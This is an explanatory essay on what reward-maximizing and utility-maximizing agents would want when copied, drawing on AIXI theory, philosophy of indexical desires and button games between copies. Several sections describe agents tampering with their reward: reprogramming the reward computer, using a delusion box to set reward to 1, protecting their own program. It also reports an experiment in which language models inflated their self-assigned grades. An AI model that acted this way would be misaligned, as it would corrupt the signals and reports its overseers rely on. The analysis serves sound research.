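# What a reward-maximizing agent wants when it is copied

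## What a reinforcement learner is and what copying does to it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from a numerical score. The agent acts, and the world's response includes a number called the reward. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over time. Developers have used the method to build champion game-playing programs and to improve language models at mathematics and programming. Its theory mostly concerns a single agent with a single stream of rewards. But anyone who can run a program can also copy it, memory included, which produces two agents with the same past and separate streams of rewards. What such an agent would want, before and after the copying, depends on exactly what its goal is.

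### The loop and the value of a policy

The theory divides time into steps. At step *t* the agent chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>* and receives a percept *e<sub>t</sub>*, which consists of an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a humanoid robot. Its observations are camera images and microphone signals, its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs, and its reward combines something like its battery level with praise or punishment from a teacher. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess player, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step.

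The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. Textbooks often use a simpler setting in which only the current state of the world matters. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats that setting as a special case of the one with full histories. Full histories are useful here because they let us define "the same past" exactly. Two running instances of a program have the same past if their histories match symbol for symbol.

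The value of a policy π in an environment ν, for an agent whose history so far is *h*, is its expected discounted reward:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k \;\middle|\; h\right]$$

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times, and so on. 𝔼 is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the result between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range, and it doesn't change which policy is best.

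Suppose the robot's reward is the charge it takes on at each step, and only three steps remain. It can stay at a weak socket nearby, which gives 0.5 every time. Or it can walk to a strong charger, which gives nothing at first, then 0.8, then 1 with probability 0.9 (and otherwise 0). Leaving out the factor in front, the sums are:

| Policy | Expected rewards | Sum with γ = 0.9 | Sum with γ = 0.5 |
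|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the weak socket | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355 | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875 |
| Walk to the strong charger | 0, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 + 0.72 + 0.729 = 1.449 | 0 + 0.4 + 0.225 = 0.625 |

The robot walks if it is patient and stays if it is impatient. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, also allow an agent with a fixed lifetime, for which every reward up to the last step counts equally and later rewards count for nothing. All of these schemes weight a reward by when it arrives and have no term for where it arrives, because with one agent there is only one place.

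An agent in this loop need not seek reward. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) replace *r<sub>k</sub>* in the same value formula with an arbitrary utility function of the history. A reward-seeking agent is then the case where the utility function returns the latest reward.

### Two ideal agents

The simplest ideal agent already knows its environment. Researchers write the true environment as μ and call the agent AIμ, or AIMU. Aslanides (2017) explains in *AIXIjs* that AIMU has nothing to learn, so it only has to plan, and it follows a policy with the highest value in μ. Aslanides and colleagues describe a test world in which the agent moves around a grid. Stepping onto an empty tile gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. A dispenser tile looks just like an empty tile but gives a reward of 100 with some fixed probability.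 Given enough time, the best policy is to go to the dispenser with the highest probability and stay there. AIMU can do that from the start, while an agent that doesn't know the grid has to find the tile first.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the counterpart for an agent that starts out ignorant. It treats every computer program that might be producing its percepts as a candidate environment. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI drops a program as soon as a percept contradicts it. If only two programs were left, one of 10 bits and one of 12, their weights would be 1/1024 and 1/4096, and AIXI would give them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Hutter writes the simplest version of the agent, with a lifetime of *m* steps and no discounting, in one line:

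$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer that runs program *q* on the agent's actions, and the last sum is the total weight of the programs that would output one particular sequence of percepts. The bracket is the reward still to come in that sequence. The remaining sums and maxima alternate in order of time. These sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the best action at each step.

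AIXI is an ideal with well-known defects. Leike and Hutter proved that no finite computation can approximate it, although finite computation can approximate a version whose expected reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible. Their paper *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI's behavior also depends heavily on the choice of universal computer *U*. Under one choice of *U*, AIXI expects zero reward forever if it ever departs from some arbitrary routine, so it keeps to the routine as long as the routine yields tolerable rewards. Those are problems with AIXI's beliefs and the computing power it needs. Copying causes a problem in the bracket of rewards, so it also affects AIMU, which has no false beliefs.

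Both agents stand outside the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic and compare them to someone playing a video game, who sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and is not an object in it. When an agent is part of its world, the world is larger than the agent and may contain other copies of it, in which case the agent no longer has well-defined input and output channels.

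Recent work tries to model the agent as part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues define agents with beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and such an agent can infer that a copy of itself will probably act as it does. This improves the agent's beliefs about itself but doesn't change its goal, because the value formula still adds up the rewards in the history of one "ego-agent". They also cover worlds with *N* agents, but each has its own history and rewards from the start, and none is copied later. In 2012 Hutter included copies in a list of social questions that he called largely unexplored, and he guessed that AIXI would probably replicate if it believed that clones were useful for its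 own goals. That seems right, but it assumes that "its own goals" still refers to one thing once the clone exists.

Everything above concerns reward maximizers, which are agents that choose actions to maximize the expected total reward arriving at their own input. A system trained with rewards need not be one. Most practical algorithms, as Meulemans and colleagues describe them, roughly follow Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which is to do more of what worked in the past and less of what did not. Training uses reward to adjust the program, and the finished program may contain nothing that represents reward. A chess program that learned from wins and losses can choose good moves by features of the board, and it will go on choosing them after training, when it no longer receives reward. Training can also produce a program that plans for reward. Whether large trained models do this is an empirical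 question, separate from what a reward maximizer would want.

### Wanting something for oneself

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) helps clarify the word "own". Person A wants to lead and person B wants to follow. Both are happiest if A leads and B follows, so they favor exactly the same possible worlds. Yet they want different things and behave differently as a result.

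The point first became prominent for beliefs. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped because he came to believe something he could only put as "I am making a mess". His name can't replace the "I", because "John Perry is making a mess" would have sent him to his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which still uses "I".

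Lewis (1979) extended the argument to desires in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Both want their world to be exactly as it is. If one of them also came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but he still would not want the world to be different in any way. So the new desire can't be about which world is real.

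Lewis's other example is closer to copying. Rudolf Lingens, a character he takes from Perry, is an amnesiac lost in a library who wants to find his way out. Some possible worlds contain several people who fit everything Lingens knows about himself, and some of them get out while others stay lost. Lingens wants to live in such a world if he is one of the people who get out, and not otherwise, so no ranking of worlds can capture his preference.

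A preference of this kind is *indexical*. It depends on which individual in the world the agent is, so a ranking of worlds alone cannot express it. The wish to have dinner oneself is an example. An *impersonal* preference, such as the wish that nobody should go hungry, ranks whole worlds and is the same whichever individual holds it. Lewis treats the impersonal kind as a special case of the indexical kind, the desire to inhabit a certain sort of world. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that this misdescribes the many desires that rank outcomes in which the person who has the desire does not exist. The objection looks strong for people who care what happens after their death. It does not undermine the distinction, and if anything it supports treating impersonal preferences as a separate kind.

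The swap test is a simple way to tell whether a copy's preference is indexical. It compares two situations that differ only in which copy receives what, and a preference is indexical if copies who share it disagree about which situation is better. Suppose two copies of one person take the same train, one in a window seat and the other on the aisle, and compare this with the same journey with the seats exchanged. A copy that cares only about the total comfort on board has no reason to prefer either journey. If each copy wants the window for itself, they have the same desire but reason to prefer opposite journeys, so their preference is indexical. Someone who wants one particular body to be comfortable may also prefer one of the journeys, but this preference isn't indexical, because everyone who shared it would prefer the same journey.

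### The fork

Copying an agent's program and memory gives two instances with the same history *h*. If the policy is deterministic, both choose the same action, because a policy is a function of the history. Their histories stay identical as long as they receive the same percepts. If they receive different percepts after the same action *a<sub>t</sub>*, one instance has the history *h a<sub>t</sub> e<sub>t</sub>* and the other has *h a<sub>t</sub> e′<sub>t</sub>*, and from then on the same program may act differently in each. If the policy involves chance, the instances could diverge earlier by choosing different actions from the same history.

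Suppose a technician copies the charging robot's program and memory into a second body overnight. In the morning, one robot wakes next to the weak socket and collects 0.5 at each of three steps. The other wakes in an empty hall and collects nothing. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 1.355 for the first and 0 for the second, and each figure is correct for the instance it describes. But the evening before, there was only one robot, with one history, and it may have been able to influence whether the technician made the copy. To compare its options, it needed a value for being copied. The formula has a single reward *r<sub>k</sub>* at each step *k*, but the next day there are two rewards at every step, one for each robot.

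More knowledge would not help the robot. Even if it were AIMU and knew in the evening exactly what rewards both bodies would receive, it would have no rule for turning the two sequences of rewards into one number. A designer can supply such a rule, for instance by counting only the original body's rewards or by adding the two sequences together, and researchers have proposed several value functions for agents with copies. These functions give different answers, and the original objective of maximizing future reward gives no reason to choose one over another.

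## Why maximizing one's own reward points to one instance

While the charging robot is the only one of its kind, "more reward for me" and "a world with more reward in it" amount to the same goal. After the copying they come apart. Each robot can still apply the value formula to its own history and get a definite answer, but the two answers may favor opposite outcomes. The argument that a reward maximizer's preference is therefore indexical is short:

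1. A reward maximizer ranks its actions by the reward it expects in its own history.
2. After a fork, one world contains two continuing histories, and these can contain different rewards.
3. A ranking of worlds gives each world a single place, so it cannot tell the agent which of the two histories to score.
4. So what the agent prefers depends on which copy it is.

### From one history to two

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, include the reward signal in what the agent perceives and define the agent's goal as maximizing the reward it receives. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter compute the value of a policy by adding up the rewards in every history the agent might have, weighted by each history's probability. A number that arrives at another robot's input is not among those rewards. It can matter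 only indirectly, for example if it changes how the other robot behaves and this changes what the first robot receives.

The step from histories to worlds needs a little more care. A complete description of a world *W* includes the rewards of every robot in it. Write *G*(*W*, *i*) for the discounted reward that instance *i* collects in that world:

$$G(W,i)=\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\,r_k^{\,i}$$

An impersonal preference is a function *u*(*W*), with no *i* in it. One such function could represent both copies' preferences if their versions of *G* always ranked worlds in the same order, even if their rewards differed. For example, the rankings would match if R always received half of L's reward. But if L's reward is higher in one world than in another, and R's is lower, any ranking of those two worlds is wrong for at least one copy.

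A reward maximizer ranks what philosophers call centered worlds, which are worlds with an individual and a time marked in them. Ninan notes in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* that people often state Lewis's theory in these terms. Lewis's amnesiac in the library has a preference among centered worlds.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes the same point about selfish people. Depending on a coin toss, Sleeping Beauty either wakes once or wakes twice with no memory of the first time. In another version, the toss determines whether one or two copies of her exist. Selfish copies all have the preference "everything to me!", but they disagree about which states of the world are better because each wants the gain for herself. Copies that care about everyone's total or average well-being, or about some outside cause, agree about which states are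 better.

### One button, two copies

Suppose the two robots wake in separate rooms, one with the letter L on the wall and the other with the letter R. Each room has a button. If either robot presses its button, the robot in room L receives a reward of 10 and the robot in room R receives 0. If neither does, each receives 6. Both robots know all of this, and there are no other rewards.

| What the robot maximizes | Button pressed | Button left alone | Choice |
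|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward, as L | 10 | 6 | Press |
| Its own reward, as R | 0 | 6 | Leave it |
| The sum of both rewards | 10 | 12 | Leave it |

L presses and R does not, although they run the same program and neither is wrong about any fact.

A single choice isn't enough to identify a robot's goal. With 4 in place of 6, a robot that maximizes the sum would press, since 10 is more than 8, and so would a selfish L. The swap test separates the two goals by comparing a world where L gets 10 and R gets 0 with one where L gets 0 and R gets 10. Each selfish robot prefers the world in which it gets the 10, while a robot that maximizes the sum is indifferent.

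A difference in behavior between two agents also doesn't establish that they have indexical preferences. Ninan discusses an example, originally Perry's, in which a bear chases one of two hikers. Both hikers know which of them the bear is chasing, know that he will be mauled unless he curls up, and want him to be safe. He curls up, while his companion calls for help. They act differently because they have different beliefs about who they are, but they want the same outcome. L and R want different outcomes, so they would vote against each other if a technician offered to press the button for them and asked for their votes.

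The robots agree as long as neither has looked at the wall. Their histories are then identical, and if each gives itself a 50% chance of being L, the expected reward is 5 for pressing the button and 6 for not pressing it. (The 50% is contentious; Armstrong argues against using probability in cases like this.) But they agree only because they don't know which robot they are. Each still wants the reward at its own input, so L will want to press the button as soon as it sees its letter.

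Copies may also cooperate without caring about each other's reward. Suppose both robots start with a reward of 6, and each has its own button that adds 4 to its own reward and takes 6 from the other's. If only one robot presses, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both press, each gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a robot that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will press, because pressing gains it 4 whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that instead treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Such a robot expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 6 if neither presses with 4 if both do, and does not press. Both kinds of robot maximize their own reward and differ only in how they predict the copy's choice. Better prediction would not resolve the conflict over the original button, because R gets nothing whenever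 anyone presses it.

### How the wiring affects the conflict

So far each robot has had a separate reward channel, but a builder could connect the robots differently. Suppose there are two scores, and pressing the button makes L's score 10 and R's 0, while both are 6 if nobody presses it. The wiring then determines which numbers reach the robots' inputs as rewards.

| Wiring | Rewards to L and R if pressed | Rewards to L and R if left alone | What the robots want |
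|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | 10 and 0 | 6 and 6 | L wants it pressed, R doesn't |
| L's score broadcast to both | 10 and 10 | 6 and 6 | Both want it pressed |
| Average of the scores sent to both | 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 | Both want it left alone |
| L's score sent only to L | 10 and 0 | 6 and 0 | L wants it pressed, R is indifferent |

The robots' interests coincide under the broadcast and under the pooled average, because both inputs then always receive the same number. Under the broadcast, both robots want the button pressed, which is bad for R's score, but that score no longer reaches either input. Under the pooled average, they make the same choice as a robot that maximizes the sum of both scores, since the average is half the sum.

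This agreement depends on the wiring staying as it is. If L discovered a switch that added 1 to its own input and cut off R's, it would use the switch under either arrangement, because it never cared about R's input. A builder who wants copies to care about each other has to change their goal, because shared wiring only gives them the same incentives, and only while neither can tamper with it.

When the channel reaches only L, nothing L or R does with the button changes R's reward, so R doesn't oppose L over it. R would still want to connect its own input if it could, at least when rewards are positive. If the rewards were all penalties, R would prefer to stay disconnected. This assumes that a disconnected input reads 0. If it supplied no number, R's value would be undefined, and the builder would have to decide what value to give a missing reward.

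*Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) studies a practical case with another way of assigning reward to copies. Some wireless networks send several copies of a data packet in the hope that at least one gets through, and the paper models the packet as an agent that can copy itself. The task counts the costs of all the copies, but only the best copy's success. In the standard multi-agent algorithm used for comparison, only the best copy receives the reward for success. Wolfe and colleagues point out that the copies then compete even though the task as a whole is cooperative. Their own algorithm rewards every copy for reaching the goal while it learns, and counts only the best result when it decides which copies to send out.

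One of their examples shows how far a single copy's reward can diverge from the group's. A stable option gives an average reward of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy option gives an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 30. A copy that receives the reward from its own option should choose the stable one. But if only the better of two copies' results counts, the group's reward averages about 11 when both choose the stable option and about 22 when both choose the noisy one.

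Rewarding only the winner happens to work well here. Suppose a copy receives its result only when it beats the other copy. Under the same two distributions, its expected reward against a stable copy is about 14 if it chooses the noisy option and about 5 if it chooses the stable one. Against a noisy copy, it is about 11 and 6. So selfish copies would both choose the noisy option, which is the best pair of choices for the group, though they would still disagree about which of them should win.

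### A program without the word "I"

It may seem odd to say that a reward maximizer's goal is about itself, because its code contains a variable for reward but no term for the agent. Many simple programs also have no model of themselves.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai raised a similar puzzle about how people can care about themselves in particular, given that nobody is born with a detailed self-description in the brain. Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments by comparing the situation to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into a file to start reading. The number leads to different data if someone moves it to a computer with different files, but to the same data if they move the whole computer.

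The charging robot's program can work the same way. Suppose it reads its reward from memory location 512, where the hardware writes whatever arrives at the input. When the technician copies the program into a second body, the copy includes the number 512 but not the wire to the first body's input. The same line of code then reads L's reward in L's body and R's reward in R's. The code needs no information about which body it is in or whether there is a second one.

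Armstrong gives a human parallel. Two nationalists from different countries can both believe "my country right or wrong", but their beliefs would differ if each replaced "my country" with the country's name. Another commenter on Dai's post explained human selfishness by saying that people are connected only to their own nervous systems, so they feel only their own pleasures and pains. Dai had already listed this design as a possibility, with AIXI as the example, and was more worried about its consequences, such as a copy choosing one unit of pleasure for itself over two for the other copy.

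Philosophers disagree about how to describe two minds in the same internal state. Lewis imagines a madman, Heimson, who believes he is the philosopher David Hume and whose head matches Hume's in every way relevant to his beliefs. Lewis holds that Heimson and Hume have the same belief, which is true of Hume and false of Heimson. Ninan points out that many philosophers would reject this because they think a person's beliefs depend partly on things outside the head. One could likewise say that L and R share one goal that picks out different inputs, or that the same code gives them two different goals. The argument about reward works on either description, because L and R rank the same outcomes in opposite orders.

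### Naming the input

Another response is to take the "my" out of the goal by naming the input. Some philosophers think this is always possible. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that we can explain actions without attributing any indexical attitudes to the person who acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* describes their example of François, who ducks to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever replace this with the belief that François is about to be shot, and treat his desire not to be shot the same way.

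For the robot, the equivalent would be a goal such as "maximize the number arriving at the input port with serial number 0417", where 0417 is the port on L's body. This goal is coherent and impersonal. When the technician copies the program, R gets the same goal with the same serial number, so both robots prefer the world where L gets 10 and want the button pressed. R has no interest in its own reward. An agent tied to a fixed slot, such as one particular robot body, can have a goal of this kind.

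François has no duplicate, so as long as he knows who he is, he takes "François" and "I" to refer to the same person, and his ducking fits either explanation. With the robots, the two goals lead to different behavior. R presses if its goal contains L's serial number and doesn't press if its goal is its own reward.

A defender of Cappelen and Dever could reply that each robot might look up its own serial number after waking and write that into its goal. R would then want more reward at R's port, and explaining its choice would seem to need no "I". But the rule that produced this goal, "look up the number of the port you are connected to", gives different results in different bodies, so the rule depends on which copy the robot is even though the goal no longer does.

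Cappelen and Dever also have an answer to the bear example, though Ninan, who reports it, rejects it. They say the hikers behave differently because they have different actions available: only the hiker whom the bear is chasing can bring it about that *he* curls up. Even if that answer works for the hikers, it doesn't help with the button, since either robot can press it with the same effect.

An address also has to be unique. If the technician duplicates the hardware down to the serial number, "port 0417" describes two ports, and the goal is ambiguous again. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, encounters a version of this problem when inferring preferences from patterns of cells in a simulated world. Each preference is a utility function over the world's whole history. If the pattern alone determined the function, identical patterns at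 different times could not care about their own happiness without also caring about the happiness of the others. Oesterheld therefore infers the utility function from both the pattern and the time at which it exists. That separates the copies, but only by using information about their location that the pattern doesn't contain.

### Counting everyone's reward

The original goal does not include R's reward in what L maximizes, because R's reward is not in L's history. If L sees that reward on a screen, it is an observation, and the value formula adds up only rewards. A designer who considers a copy the same agent could build an agent that counts both rewards, but it would have a different goal.

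To include R's reward, the designer has to replace the single *r<sub>k</sub>* in the formula, which can be done in many ways. With the sum or the average, the robot leaves the button alone. With the larger of the two rewards, which resembles how Wolfe and colleagues count success, it presses the button. L could also give R's reward a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Pressing is then worth 10 to L and leaving the button alone is worth 6 + 6*w*, so L presses if *w* is below two thirds. The sum, the average, the maximum and any weighting that gives an agent's own reward a weight of 1 all reduce to the ordinary objective when there is only one copy, so an objective written for one agent gives no basis for choosing among them.

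This gap came up years ago in a forum discussion about adapting AIXI to worlds that contain it. One proposal was to consider every possible world containing the agent and read each world's utility from the agent's reward channel. A participant saw that this might not work if one world contained several instances that followed the same strategy but received different rewards, because it was unclear what that world's utility would be. The participant suggested that the notion of reinforcement learning might break down there. The participant seems right about the world's utility but too pessimistic about reinforcement learning as a whole. Once L and R have seen their letters, each has a well-defined reward to maximize, so the gap affects only the single robot on the evening before the copying.

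## Agents that score their own observations

A designer could also replace the reward channel with a fixed function in the robot's program that scores everything the robot has seen and done. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents like this because he expected highly intelligent reward maximizers to pursue goals that conflict with people's. The score is usually still about the agent's own experiences, so most of these agents come into conflict after a fork just as reward maximizers do.

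### Replacing the reward with a function

Dewey objects that a reward maximizer can compare possible futures only by the rewards in them, so it can't have a final goal such as winning at chess or keeping a warehouse tidy. Its builders have to arrange things so that it gets reward only when it does the job. The agent may then learn that doing the job is a useful way to get reward. Dewey thinks this arrangement will fail once the agent is as intelligent as a person, since it could find other ways to get the reward.

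*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a later version of the objection. In it, people send an agent a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because the reward and the thing it was meant to signal always occurred together.

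Dewey's first alternative is the observation-utility maximizer, which has a fixed utility function *U* of its whole history. If *h* is the history so far, it chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h_m}U(h_m)\,P(h_m\mid h\,a)$$

where *h<sub>m</sub>* ranges over the complete histories, up to the last step *m*, that could follow from taking action *a* now. *P* is the probability the agent gives to each of them.

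An observation-utility agent differs from a reward maximizer even if both use the same scoring code. Suppose a computer next to the robot runs the code for *U* and sends the robot the result as a reward. A reward maximizer predicts what the computer will send, so it has a reason to reprogram the computer if that would raise the number. An observation-utility robot uses *U* directly to score each future it considers. The forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes this as assessing plans with the current utility function instead of predicting that function's later output. A future in which someone has reprogrammed the computer gets no extra points for that, because the robot still scores it with the original function.

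*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function of the history and proves that an optimal policy exists. Continuity here means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action at step *t*, with no discounting. It should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Continuous utility functions cover many more goals than reward maximization, including several that other researchers had proposed separately, but each function still takes the history of one agent as its input.

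### Two copies with one function

When the technician copies an observation-utility robot, both copies get the same *U*, but they apply it to different histories. Suppose *U* counts the green lights the robot has seen. If the technician puts a green lamp in one robot's room, only that robot's score goes up. Each robot wants the lamp in its own room, so by the swap test their preference is indexical, because "green lights I have seen" refers to the robot itself just as "reward I have received" does.

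The exception is a function that uses the history only as evidence about something in the world. Suppose there is a single lamp in the yard, which is on with probability 0.5, and the technician will give one robot a window onto the yard. Compare two utility functions. *Sighting* is 1 if the history contains a view of the lamp while it is on, and 0 otherwise. *Estimate* is the probability that the lamp is on, given everything in the history. L's expected scores are:

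| L's utility function | Window for L | Window for R | No window, but L knows someone has turned the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sighting* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *Estimate* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With *Sighting*, each robot wants the window for itself and gains nothing from a lamp it can't see. With *Estimate*, L would score 1 half the time and 0 half the time if it had the window, which averages to the 0.5 it scores without it. So neither robot cares who gets the window, and both want the lamp on.

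This follows from a general fact about probabilities. For any quantity *w* in the world, an agent's expected future estimate of *w* equals its present estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[w\mid h_m]\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[w]$$

An agent whose utility function is its final estimate of *w* therefore ranks its actions as if it cared about *w* directly. The right-hand side doesn't depend on whose history supplied the evidence, so L and R have the same goal. They may still disagree about how to reach it if they have seen different things, but pooling their evidence would resolve the disagreement.

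The result holds only if the function draws correct conclusions from the history, including the robot's own actions. If the robot tapes a picture of a glowing lamp over its camera, its history records the taping, and a good *Estimate* function stays at 0.5. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, regard this as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards, because the designer can make the score depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The forum post *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* objects that such a function still takes as input only what the agent can see, not what is happening outside it. Both points seem right. *Estimate* is about the yard, but if it misreads some kinds of evidence, the robot has a reason to produce that evidence.

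### The value learner

Designers may not know the right utility function in advance. For this case Dewey defines a value learner, which considers many candidate functions and weighs each by its probability given the history:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h\,a)\sum_{U}U(h_m)\,P(U\mid h_m)$$

The designer has to supply the candidate utility functions and a rule, *P*(*U* | *h<sub>m</sub>*), for what counts as evidence about them. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. One candidate function gives 1 if the sandwich is delivered to the home, and the other gives 1 if it is delivered to the workplace. If the customer's calendar makes work 90% likely and the drone expects no further evidence, flying to the workplace has an expected utility of 0.9 and flying to the home has 0.1. If the customer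 then phones from home, the drone prefers to fly to the home instead.

The inner sum is a fixed function of the history, so a value learner is an observation-utility maximizer with a complicated utility function, and the same test applies to it. Its goal can become indexical in two ways.

Copies of an agent can end up wanting different things if every goal the agent considers possible refers to its own observations. Suppose a robot is unsure whether it should count green lights or red lights, but either way it would count the lights that it has seen itself. Once its copies learn that green is right, each will want the green lamp in its own room.

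The evidence rule can have the same effect even if every candidate is about the outside world. Suppose the technician copies the drone, the copies work for two different customers, Ann and Bob, and the rule is that the right utility function is the one favored by whoever places the drone's orders. One drone learns to care about Ann's lunch and the other about Bob's, so if there is only one sandwich left, they want different people to have it. If the rule names Ann instead, both drones try to find out what Ann wants, and they disagree only when their evidence differs.

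So Dewey's value learner can fall on either side, depending on what the designer puts into it. The problem Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe makes it harder to leave this choice to learning. Before the fork, "the number at my input is high", "the number at port 0417 is high" and "the customer is satisfied" could all have been true at the same times. A learner that treats all three as candidates would then have no evidence to tell them apart, even though a pair of copies would have very different goals depending on which one they learned.

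A careless evidence rule can also give a single agent a reason to manipulate its own evidence. The formula uses the probability of each *U* given the *future* history, so the drone may prefer futures that favor an easily satisfied candidate. If the rule treats every message in the inbox as coming from the customer, a drone already near the home could send itself a message placing the customer there. A rule that correctly estimates a fixed fact about the customer doesn't allow this, for the same reason that the window was worth nothing under *Estimate*. Everitt and colleagues point out a different problem for agents whose utility function itself changes as they learn. Such an agent will want to stop learning if it judges the future by its current function. Dewey's formula avoids this because the whole weighted sum stays fixed while the weights respond to evidence.

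### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examines what several kinds of agent would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. In its thought experiment, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and sends the box a short program. The box runs the program on whatever comes from the world, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

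| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking agent | Observations that meet a fixed goal, once, and preferably soon | Feeds itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking agent | Each correct prediction of its next input | Feeds itself a series that is easy to predict |
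| Knowledge-seeking agent | A history it considered improbable beforehand | Does not use the box consistently |

A learning agent first has to become confident enough that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability that the reward maximizer assigns to this, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

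The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence that the box exists. Its utility halves with each step it takes to reach the goal. If three fake observations would be enough and the real task takes ten steps, the agent would get 1/8 by using the box and 1/1024 by doing the task, so it will try the box if the probability that it exists is more than 1/128. This is an observation-utility agent, with no reward channel and a utility that is a fixed function of its observations. Replacing reward with a function therefore does not by itself prevent self-deception. A function that also took the agent's actions into account, as Dewey's framework allows, could withhold credit for observations that the agent had written itself.

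The reward maximizer can change its reward and leave the rest of its input alone, so it can still observe its surroundings, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and lose that information. Ring and Orseau also consider a simplified world that can overwrite the agent's program. They argue that an optimal reward maximizer with a delusion box will then behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact, because it can lose reward only by losing its program.

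L and R can conflict even if each has a box that could give it a reward of 1 forever. If there is only enough electricity for one box, each agent wants the power for its own. L also has no reason to protect R's program unless R is useful to it.

Training can lead language models to inflate their own grades. In a small experiment, reported in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, one model's reward on news summaries rose to about 0.95, while an outside measure of quality stayed at about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward instead, quality was about 0.20. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on average when the grade didn't affect reward, and by about 0.92 when it did. This doesn't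 establish that the models wanted reward, since training could have made high grades more common without any such desire.

### Knowledge for whom?

The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of the four that avoids the box, so it is a good test of whether resisting self-deception makes a goal impersonal. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior weight of the possible worlds that fit its history. A percept that rules out many worlds lowers ρ(*h*), which raises utility. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser, Orseau explained that the agent is indifferent to the box because it already knows what it would put in, so it can't gain new knowledge that way.

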